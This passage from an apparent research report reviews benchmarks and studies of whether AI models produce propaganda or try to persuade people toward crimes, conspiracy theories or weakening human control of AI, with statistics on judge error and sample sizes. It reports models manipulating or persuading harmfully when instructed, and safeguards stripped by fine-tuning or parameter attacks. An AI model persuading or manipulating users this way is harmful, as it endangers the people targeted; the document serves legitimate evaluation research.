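In *SOCIALHARMBENCH*, Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of judge can matter when the responses stay the same. They put 585 requests, 74 of them about propaganda and disinformation, to eight models. They used GPT-4o to turn documented historical events into requests, with an emphasis on abuse by governments and other institutions. A typical propaganda item asks for a state campaign that treats dissent as treason. Such a request overlaps with extremist content, which includes calls to destroy others'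 basic rights, but it differs quite a bit from recruitment for a violent group.

Two automatic judges scored every answer. The first, from a test suite called HarmBench, decides whether the response fulfils the request. The second, StrongREJECT, gives more weight to how specific and convincing the harmful material is. A higher figure is worse on both. For the 74 propaganda requests, the results in per cent were:

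| Model | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.2 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.6 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 31.1 | 26.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 58.8 |

Both judges rank the same models best and worst and rank most of the others similarly, but Qwen has the second-lowest rate under one judge and the second-highest under the other. A risk class based on rank would therefore depend on which judge the tester picked.

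With only 74 requests, small differences mean little. Claude's 5.4 per cent is four answers, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 13 per cent. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 differ by one answer under the first judge. The abstract's much higher figure for Mistral, 97 to 98 per cent, fits the results that Pandey and colleagues obtained by attacking the models, not the results of these plain requests. Their most effective attack, altering a model's parameters, pushed the rate above 90 per cent for nearly every model they tried.

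These results differ sharply from XGUARD's, where Llama 3 complied with 3.2 per cent of requests and Gemma with 97.3 per cent. Here, slightly later models from the same two families scored 25.7 and 21.6 per cent respectively, so Llama did worse. The versions, prompts and judges all differ, so it is unclear which change reversed the order. But a compliance rate evidently depends on the test as well as the model, and a regulator learns very little by comparing two developers' rates from different tests.

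### Extremism scores in system cards

Developers run their own compliance tests and publish some of the results in system cards. OpenAI scores extremism separately. In the GPT-5 card, published in 2025, it reported that recent models performed almost perfectly on its older standard test. The test had become too easy to be useful, so OpenAI built a harder set from real conversations in which existing models had not yet given ideal answers. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the share of responses on this set that did not break OpenAI's policies. For extremism, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 1.000, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.925.

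Whether this is a real decline depends on the number of conversations, which OpenAI does not give. If there were 40, 7.5 per cent would be three failures. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were equally likely to fail, all three would come from the same model 2 × 0.5³ = 25 per cent of the time, which is too often to be evidence of a difference. With 400 conversations there would be 30 failures, and all of them would come from one model by chance about twice in a billion comparisons. OpenAI writes that the declines are not statistically significant for most categories, but does not identify the exceptions.

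A footnote in the same results describes a real case of judge error. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate, down from GPT-5.4's 0.943. OpenAI investigated and traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translation. The extremism score has no such footnote. People who study or moderate extremist material often need translations, so the same error could easily affect that score, but readers cannot check whether it did.

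OpenAI changed some of its reporting in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which uses a "safe completion rate" that covers the model's actions as well as its words. The company ran these tests without its outer safeguards and states that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all safety evaluations. It also warns against comparing these scores with those in older cards, because policies, judges and test sets change.

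Anthropic's account of one extremism test shows more than a score would, because it describes what the model did. On its Transparency Hub website, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, when asked for fiction, recognised early that the conversation was escalating and pointed this out, but did not decline. It kept writing scenes that conveyed the emotional side of recruitment, and tried to balance them with disclaimers and a critical slant within the story. A judge limited to yes or no could defend either label, because novels about recruitment are legitimate and a critical one might help readers resist it, but someone could also lift the recruiter's speeches out of the story. On XGUARD's scale, a judge might put the whole text at level 1 and the speeches alone at level 3.

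Anthropic's more recent cards summarise results across many kinds of harm. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and performed in line with Opus 4.8 over longer conversations, though its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic found undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than for other recent Claude models, while longer conversations went about as well as with Mythos 5. Both models did better on claude.ai, the company's own website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions. Other businesses that build on the models may use a different system prompt, so the better results may not apply to their products.

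Google publishes the change in safety results between models, whereas OpenAI publishes rates. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the automated text-safety result differs from Gemini 3.0 Pro's by 0.10 percentage points, and the multilingual result differs by 0.11. These figures cover all of the company's content policies together. An outsider cannot work out the failure rate from the change, because a rate near 0.1 per cent and one near 10 per cent could both move by a tenth of a point. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the card to February 2026 and lists newer ones, including one for Gemini 4 Argon.

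### Longer conversations and needless refusals

In a single-turn test, the tester sends one request and grades one answer. In a multi-turn test, the tester or an attacking program can respond to the model's answers, which is closer to how a determined person would behave. A single-turn test would have missed the escalation in Anthropic's fiction case. Both kinds of test measure whether the model gives harmful help, whereas the Attempt to Persuade Eval counts a model's attempts to persuade a simulated user.

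OpenAI reports a worst-case success rate for its multi-turn tests. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The measure suits propaganda because a small chance of failure per attempt adds up, and a user may need only one good leaflet.

A model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of zero but is useless to historians, moderators and teachers. Testers therefore add harmless requests on sensitive topics and count how many the model refuses, as China's official refusal-rate tests do. Anthropic describes the over-refusal rate of Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model. OpenAI charts safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones and finds Astra better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. For extremism, the useful harmless requests are those that resemble harmful ones, because a model that answers ordinary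 questions may still refuse them. Examples include a lesson on how propaganda works, a summary of a terrorism trial and a translation for a court.

### Rare failures

A score of 1.000 invites the reader to think that the model never fails. Suppose a model passes all 300 prompts in a test. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent and the prompts were independent, the chance of seeing no failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, then, the test cannot rule out a true rate of about 1 per cent. The general shortcut is

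upper limit after zero failures ≈ 3 / n.

To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent prompts without a failure. Ruling out one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Templated prompts raise these numbers because they are not fully independent, as XGUARD's clusters illustrate. The result also applies only to requests like those in the test, so a perfect score on English prompts about one movement does not establish a limit on the failure rate for prompts in Arabic or about another movement.

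Developers can use real traffic to test a model on large numbers of conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes taking past conversations with GPT-5.5, having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and grading the results automatically. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. This method estimates how often violations occur in ordinary use, where very few people ask for propaganda. The hard test sets estimate how often the model fails when someone does ask, and that rate could be worrying even if the rate in ordinary use is tiny.

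Forecasts of rates this low are hard to check. Two months earlier, OpenAI had put GPT-5.5's harassment rate at about 0.056 per cent, or 56 in 100,000. It has since changed its method so much that it no longer considers GPT-5.5's production rates comparable with that estimate. OpenAI also cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours.

### Judge error at low rates

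That caution has a simple mathematical basis. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

A judge that catches 90 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless ones will overstate low failure rates. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the measured rate is 0.9 + 2.97 = 3.87 per cent, and fewer than a quarter of the flagged responses are harmful. If a new version of the model fails twice as often, the measured rate rises only to 4.74 per cent. The same judge understates high rates, so a true 75 per cent is measured as about 68. Errors of this size would therefore have fairly little effect on XGUARD's scores for its worst models, but Llama 3's 3.2 per cent could consist largely of false alarms.

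Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

With the right values of s and f, the judge's false alarm rate, the correction turns 3.87 per cent back into 1 per cent. But if the tester believes that f is 4 per cent when it is really 3, the corrected rate is negative, which is impossible. Correcting low rates requires a very precise estimate of f, which means having people label many harmless responses.

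Missed failures are harder to find than false alarms. If a judge catches 60 of the 100 harmful responses in a set of 10,000 and raises no false alarms, people can easily check those 60. The other 40 are among the 9,940 responses that passed, and a specialist who reads 200 of those at random should expect to find fewer than one harmful response. Nikolaev and Mattheis faced the same problem and called their count of extremist documents a lower bound. A tester can do somewhat better by concentrating on passed responses that a second judge flags, or by adding known harmful responses to the set and counting how many the judge catches.

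Small judging errors add up over repeated attacks. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, a model that never gives harmful help still has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 independent attempts. Specialists should therefore read every apparent success in a long attack before it counts against the model.

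## Tests of whether a model will try to persuade

Compliance tests usually grade how a model responds to the person who makes a harmful request. A recruiter could also give a model standing instructions and let it talk to other people. The person typing to the model is then the target, who has asked for nothing harmful and may object. Testers need to cover this case separately, because a model that refuses to help with a crime may still try to talk someone into committing it.

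### Refusing to help but agreeing to persuade

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would try to persuade people to commit crimes it refuses to help with. They instructed the model to persuade a simulated user of each of 100 statements urging people to commit serious crimes, and it tried in 59 cases. When they removed the instruction and had the user ask for help with the same acts, GPT-4o refused all 100 times.

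A plausible cause of the gap is where the harmful idea appears. Developers train models to refuse requests for harmful help, which usually come from the user. In the persuasion version, the harmful idea is in the system prompt, which models learn to follow, and the user's message condemns the crime, so nothing in that message looks like a harmful request. But the two versions also differ in other ways, including who wants the crime committed and what the model has to write, so the result cannot show which difference matters most.

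GPT-4o would have received a perfect score on these 100 topics in a compliance test that included only requests for practical help. XGUARD includes requests for propaganda, but as a finished post or article, so it doesn't test whether a model will keep arguing with someone who disagrees.

### How the Attempt to Persuade Eval works

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and its academic co-authors built the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). It counts as an attempt any content whose apparent goal is to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. In their paper on APE, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues argue that an attempt that fails on one person may work on another, and that on criminal topics even a low success rate could cause serious harm.

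APE has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories:

- benign facts
- benign opinions, such as which dessert is better
- controversial claims (50 issues, each argued both ways)
- conspiracy theories
- statements that would weaken human control over AI, such as a demand for unrestricted access to a computer system
- plainly harmful acts.

The plainly harmful category has 20 topics on each of five subjects: physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture. Many models resist writing such a list, so the researchers generated it with a copy of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed, and then checked the topics by hand.

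The model under test plays the persuader, and its system prompt instructs it to persuade the user of a given statement. GPT-4o plays the persuadee, a simulated person whose belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. The persuadee opens with an objection, the persuader replies, and they continue for three rounds. The standard test is short because, in ten-round trials, the models made fewer attempts to persuade as conversations drifted off topic or into flattery. The main results come from the persuader's first reply.

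GPT-4o also acts as the judge model. It reads the whole conversation but judges only whether the persuader's latest message is an attempt to persuade. A smaller model checks for outright refusals. Each reply is therefore an attempt, a refusal, or an answer that neither refuses nor tries to persuade, and the attempt rate is the share of replies that are attempts. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B often neither refused nor tried to persuade. When told to argue for a crime, for example, it argued for studying criminals' methods to protect people. A test that checked only for refusals would have counted that reply as a failure.

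### How far to trust the grading

Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, after practising together on borderline cases. They left out refusals, which are easy to recognise, and balanced the sample to include enough non-attempts. The judge's labels matched the researchers' majority label on 84 per cent of messages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. On plainly harmful topics, the match fell to 77 per cent and kappa to 0.55, although the researchers agreed with one another more on these topics than overall. The judge is therefore less reliable on the topics that matter most for safety, though its error rate in a normal run is probably lower than on this deliberately difficult sample.

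Kowal and colleagues also had five models judge the same GPT-4o conversations. On plainly harmful topics, the attempt rate ranged from 56 to 65 per cent depending on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the persuadee instead of GPT-4o, the range was 57 to 74 per cent, and GPT-4o's refusals fell from 28 to 19 per cent. GPT-4o usually tried to persuade in every combination, but none gives a precise rate. The paper contains three figures for GPT-4o under nearly the same conditions: 59 per cent in the comparison with direct help, 64 per cent in the test of different judges, and about 69 per cent as the average across the five harmful subjects. With 100 topics and a true rate of 64 per cent, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so random variation could explain this spread, as it could a ten-point gap between two models.

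The judge could not reliably grade the strength of an attempt. When the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade at a set intensity, the judge identified the level 86 per cent of the time on a two-level scale but only about 2 per cent on a 100-point scale. APE therefore counts a half-hearted sentence and a skilful appeal equally.

### The August 2025 results

The researchers tested twelve models from five developers. All of them argued for benign facts and opinions, and most also argued for conspiracy theories and controversial claims. They differed most on the plainly harmful topics:

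- OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused almost every time.
- Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro made attempts in roughly 30 per cent of cases.
- GPT-4o made attempts in most cases, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on nearly every subject.

A model's size and price were poor predictors of how often it tried to persuade. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested, was among the least likely to try, while Claude 4 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, made more attempts than the cheaper Claude models.

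GPT-4o's rate also varied widely by subject. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy to remove its safeguards, using OpenAI's own customisation service, and its attempt rates (in per cent) rose to nearly 100:

| Subject | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 83 | 100 |
| Human trafficking | 67 | 100 |
| Mass murder | 48 | 93 |
| Sexual assault of minors | 54 | 99 |
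| Torture | 91 | 100 |

Kowal and colleagues sent early results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that Google quickly started work on the problem, and that the next version of Gemini 2.5 tried to persuade on extreme topics at a rate more than 50 percentage points lower than earlier versions. The disclosure may well have helped, but some of the fall could be an ordinary effect of retraining, since the rate had already jumped between two earlier versions of the same model.

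### The February 2026 re-test

Six months later the team tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). They report that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had almost stopped trying to persuade on plainly harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request, and only two old, small models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, had been more compliant. The cheaper Gemini 3 Flash made fewer attempts than Gemini 3 Pro, the reverse of the pattern in the Gemini 2 series.

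The result for Gemini 3 Pro depended heavily on its reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The approximate attempt rates on plainly harmful topics were:

| Model and conditions | Attempt rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, any reasoning setting | near 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, any reasoning setting | near 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | 90 |
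| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, two sentences removed from the prompt | 75 |

The claim in the post's title that Gemini "worsened" is true of the low setting. At the high setting, Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion less often than the 35 per cent reported for its predecessor. A developer who tested only one setting would have reported an improvement at the high setting or a sharp deterioration at the low one. If customers can choose the setting, the worst result matters most for residual risk, because a determined misuser can try every setting.

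The wording of the prompt mattered less. When the team removed two sentences that presented the task as research and stressed the importance of success, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade on three-quarters of the topics, so the research framing alone cannot explain its compliance. In 2025 the team had also replaced the research framing with five other roles, including an online debater, a political strategist and a chatbot in a peer support forum. The rates for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B changed little. However, those trials covered only two models, and other models may be less stable, since Gemini 3 Pro was sensitive to its reasoning setting.

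Google does not appear to have replied publicly to the February results. In its own report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google also found that the model was more likely to try to manipulate than earlier models were, but found no evidence that it was more effective at it. Google DeepMind (2026) said in a March note that its manipulation research did not cover safeguards on topics such as terrorism, which it tests separately.

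### Terrorism and radicalisation

APE has no separate score for terrorism or radicalisation. Terrorism is not among the five harmful subjects, and the February re-test did not add it. Both FAR.AI posts present terrorist recruitment as a central concern, and the 2025 paper opens with an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro tries to persuade a user to join ISIS. That example shows that the model could do this under test conditions, but not how often it would.

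The subjects closest to extremism are physical violence and mass murder, but they are imperfect substitutes for it. One published topic is urging people to attack random pedestrians to spread fear. It names no out-group or cause, so it falls outside Berger's definition of extremism. A model might refuse to argue for senseless violence yet agree to argue for a movement with a grievance and a political programme, or the reverse. GPT-4o's rates were 48 per cent for mass murder and 83 per cent for physical violence, so a result on one violent subject can be a poor predictor of the result on another.

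Results on conspiracy theories may be as relevant to recruitment as results on plainly harmful topics, since a recruiter can begin with a story about a hidden enemy and leave violence for later. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse on these theories, refusing to argue for them or for weakening human control of AI only 15 to 20 per cent of the time, up from about zero in earlier models. A model that almost never tries to persuade people on plainly harmful topics could therefore still produce the milder material that a recruiter uses early on.

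Testers could fill this gap themselves, because FAR.AI has published the code and the procedure for generating topics. They would need more than 20 topics, though, because a model that never tried to persuade on 20 independent topics could still have a true attempt rate of about 14 per cent.

### Attempts without an instruction

All the results so far come from models that were instructed to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, that was told only to hold a conversation about the topic. The model still argued for 91 per cent of the benign facts and 23 per cent of the conspiracy theories, but for none of the plainly harmful acts.

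The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 truthful arguments about harmless subjects. Its rate of persuasion attempts rose to 59 per cent on conspiracy theories and 4 per cent on plainly harmful acts. Training on examples of a deliberately evil character raised the rate on harmful acts to 82 per cent. The experiment used one small model, and 4 per cent represents only a few topics, but the increase on conspiracy theories is too large to dismiss. A company that trains a model to sell products or win debates should therefore run APE again afterwards, even if the training data contained nothing harmful.

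### Results on later models

Published APE results appear to stop with models from late 2025, so newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have no known APE score. Other tests cover some later models but measure different things. *CogManip* (2026) scores models on 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios. It places Gemini 3.1 Pro among the four highest of 13 models and GPT-5.4 lower, similar to the pattern FAR.AI found.

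That resemblance is weak evidence, because a model's rank on one such test is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six models by how often they manipulated in five settings, including bargaining, debate and sales. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The most manipulative model in debate was the least manipulative in sales.

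Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, found a similar problem when they ran nine automated persuasion tests, not including APE, on 15 models. The average correlation between the eight reliable tests was 0.25, and among the five most capable models it was zero, partly because most of the scores mix ability with willingness. One test asked for paragraphs in support of false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64 per cent of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of defending it, which lowered its score. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the simulated reader 91 per cent of the time, against a median of 63 per cent for all the models. Some of that lead may reflect which claims it agreed to defend. Even so, a model with a low persuasion score is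 not necessarily a poor persuader.

APE avoids part of this confusion because it measures only willingness and has a separate category for replies that neither refuse nor persuade. It therefore gives no information about a model's ability to persuade.

### How much an attempt rate can support

APE is quick and easy to repeat. A full run takes about ten minutes through a developer's API, or half an hour for an open-weight model on a single specialist chip. Mutalib Begmuratov repeated part of it during a five-week training project in January 2026 and found that four open-weight models tried to persuade on conspiracy theories 85 to 100 per cent of the time. APE also avoids exposing volunteers to arguments for murder or terrorism.

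APE ignores the persuadee's final belief, so relying on simulated persuadees weakens it less than it weakens tests that ask a simulated person whether they have changed their mind. But the model still has to respond to what the persuadee says, and in the published runs the persuadee always starts out firmly opposed. A real recruiter would look for people who are already angry, lonely or sympathetic. A model might refuse to persuade such people more often because they seem vulnerable, or less often because the conversation contains no moral objection that points out the harm. APE's published results don't show which is more likely.

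A low attempt rate shows only that the model usually refuses when it is asked plainly. Because the test topics are public, a developer could train a model, deliberately or by accident, to refuse them without making it refuse similar requests. A regulator could guard against this by keeping a second set of topics secret and testing the model on them at every setting that customers can select.

A high attempt rate is easier to interpret, because it shows that the model lacks a safeguard, which a developer can try to fix before release. The rate does not measure how many people the model would convince, and many of the arguments counted in Gemini 3 Pro's 90 per cent attempt rate could be ones that would repel any reader.

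## Experiments that measure changes in people's beliefs

Experiments on volunteers can show whether a model's arguments change people's minds, but researchers can't run them with extremist content. If the arguments worked, some volunteers would become more sympathetic to violence, and nobody could guarantee to reverse the change. Kowal and colleagues accept that researchers cannot ethically test persuasion about topics such as terrorism on people. Any conclusion about extremism is therefore an inference from results on milder topics. For the same ethical reason, a careful researcher would screen out the angry and isolated people whom a recruiter would look for.

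### Google DeepMind's nine studies

In their study of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues chose policy, finance and health as the milder topics. They recruited 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. In the policy studies, they asked participants about issues such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safer fund and a riskier one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented supplements.

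Participants, split roughly equally into three groups, first rated their view from 0 to 100. One group then read the one-sided information cards, and the other two chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model the same hidden goal in both chat groups. With explicit steering, they also told it to use manipulative techniques. With non-explicit steering, they told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.

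The researchers counted changes in people's beliefs in two ways, depending on their starting position. People who were neutral or already leaned towards the favoured side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, even though the person has barely changed their mind.

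The researchers also measured willingness to act. Participants could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up part of a bonus payment to support a campaign group, back their investment or try the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers debriefed participants at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the finance studies, 316 people strengthened their belief after explicit steering and 328 did not, compared with 99 and 489 in the control group. The odds ratio is therefore

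(316 / 328) / (99 / 489) ≈ 4.76.

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. Strengthening was about three times as common in one group as in the other (49 against 17 per cent), although the odds ratio was 4.76.

The odds ratios below compare explicit steering to the cards, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

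| Domain | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Petition or advice | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The policy results are the most relevant to political persuasion, and they are modest. Explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 56 per cent of eligible participants, compared with 47 per cent for the cards. About 15 per cent then gave up some of their bonus for a campaign group, compared with 12 per cent for the cards, but this difference was not statistically significant. Measuring only beliefs would have given little indication of how few people would pay to support them.

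On health topics, the non-explicit version strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did, with an odds ratio of 0.73. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made its conversation dull. They also found that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. A developer could therefore make a model look less persuasive by giving the control group more persuasive cards.

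The study does not establish how much the model's effect varied between countries, because it gives odds ratios by domain and not by country. It does compare how common each outcome was in each country, with the chat and card groups pooled. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to act or pay, yet they strengthened their beliefs less often. But people in one country may sign more petitions whatever they have read, so the pooled figures could differ between countries even if the model had the same effect everywhere.

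The finding that propensity did not reliably predict efficacy comes mainly from the policy studies, the only ones in which the researchers counted manipulative cues. Telling the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies that contained such cues from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but the two chat groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. In finance and health, the model told to manipulate was significantly more effective than the other on three of the eight outcomes, all of which measured beliefs.

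Participants changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it vilified an out-group. The second pattern is a concern because extremist content depends on hostility to an out-group, but these are only correlations. The model may, for example, have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. The judge model that counted these cues was also only 57 per cent accurate on difficult cases, compared with 95 per cent on clear ones.

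The study covered only direct conversations between a model and the person it was meant to influence, not propaganda that someone generates with a model and posts elsewhere. It also excluded terrorism. Google tests its safeguards on that topic separately, but those tests cover what the model will produce, not how far it changes people's minds. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google is exploring how to test persuasion ethically in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

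### The test behind Gemini 3 Pro's release

Google based its release decision on a smaller experiment of the same kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 chatted with a model that was instructed to persuade them and allowed to use manipulative techniques, and the other 189 read cards. The study covered several versions of Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

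On most measures, both models changed significantly more minds than the cards did, and Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold, a warning level below the Critical Capability Level for manipulation. The report charts the odds ratios and their intervals, but its text gives no number for the threshold and so does not establish how far below it the model was.

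Kowal and colleagues interpret the chart differently. They point out that the odds of flipping a belief more than doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but that some of the intervals cover almost the whole chart. They think the most likely explanation is that the newer model is more persuasive and Google tested too few people to confirm it.

Their objection concerns statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose 50 people who disagree with a policy talk to an old model and another 50 talk to a new one. Fifteen of the first group change sides and 23 of the second. The odds have doubled:

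(23 / 27) / (15 / 35) ≈ 1.99.

But with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.87 to 4.5, which includes 1, so the result is not statistically significant. If the true rates were 30 and 46 per cent, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about 37 per cent of the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, the developer would need about 150 people per group. Detecting a smaller rise, from 30 to 35 per cent, would take about 1,400 per group. Only people who start out opposed can flip, so the developer would have to recruit many more people than that.

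Kowal and colleagues are therefore right that Google's result is weak evidence that the two models are equally persuasive. Their own conclusion is also uncertain, because the intervals are wide enough to include no increase and small experiments can easily exaggerate a difference. The larger study by Akbulut and colleagues does not show whether the models differ, because it tested only Gemini 3 Pro.

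A regulator deciding on a release should look at the upper end of the interval. In the example, the new model's odds could plausibly be up to 4.5 times the old model's. The developer could therefore say that the new model was below a preset alert threshold of five times the old model's odds, but not below one of three times, even though the result was "not significant".

Google's report also mentions outside testers who sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects including radicalisation and extremism. They found a low rate of overtly harmful responses, but the report doesn't give the figure. The test measured whether the model complied with the prompts and did not measure anyone's beliefs.

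### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are closer to extremist content than investment funds are, because many of them accuse a hidden enemy of doing harm. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The average changes in belief, in points, were:

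| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made no significant difference, because the standard version already argued for the theory in 97 per cent of conversations. OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to support it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. This is good evidence that the safeguard worked, but it does not measure how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be if it complied. To measure that inherent risk, a developer would have to repeat the experiment with a version that does not refuse.

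Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds. Some of the reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. In the others, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A filter that catches false statements would therefore miss some conspiracy material, and probably also propaganda that draws on a real grievance.

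Belief did not readily lead to public support. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it rose by about 9 percentage points, but neither rise was statistically significant. When the models argued against the theory, that proportion fell by about 24 points. The researchers suggest that people may be more cautious about what they say in public than about what they believe privately. Some extremist movements recruit in closed groups, where that caution may be weaker.

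These results come from undecided people whom the researchers questioned immediately afterwards. The researchers did not include a control group without a relevant conversation, because earlier experiments of this type had found almost no change in belief among people who discussed something else. Reactions also varied widely around the averages. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of the people who heard arguments for a theory moved at least 40 points towards it. Participants who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while political identity and age made no reliable difference.

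### Models against expert persuaders

An extremist group that has no model can still send a human recruiter, so the added risk depends partly on which of the two is more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, human persuaders shifted agreement by these amounts:

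- ordinary online workers, 4.7 percentage points
- professional canvassers, 6.9 points
- the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 7.2 points
- elite competitive debaters, 8.3 points.

The models shifted people's beliefs by about 13.9 points and beat the debaters, who had chosen the policies themselves, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters still did worse than the AI after eight hours of coaching with it.

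The models' advantage came from how much they could write. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. For both humans and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This fits the earlier finding that factual richness matters more than personalisation, which Akbulut and colleagues cite from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025). The advantage may not extend to leaflets and manifestos, because human authors can take as long as they need to fill those with claims.

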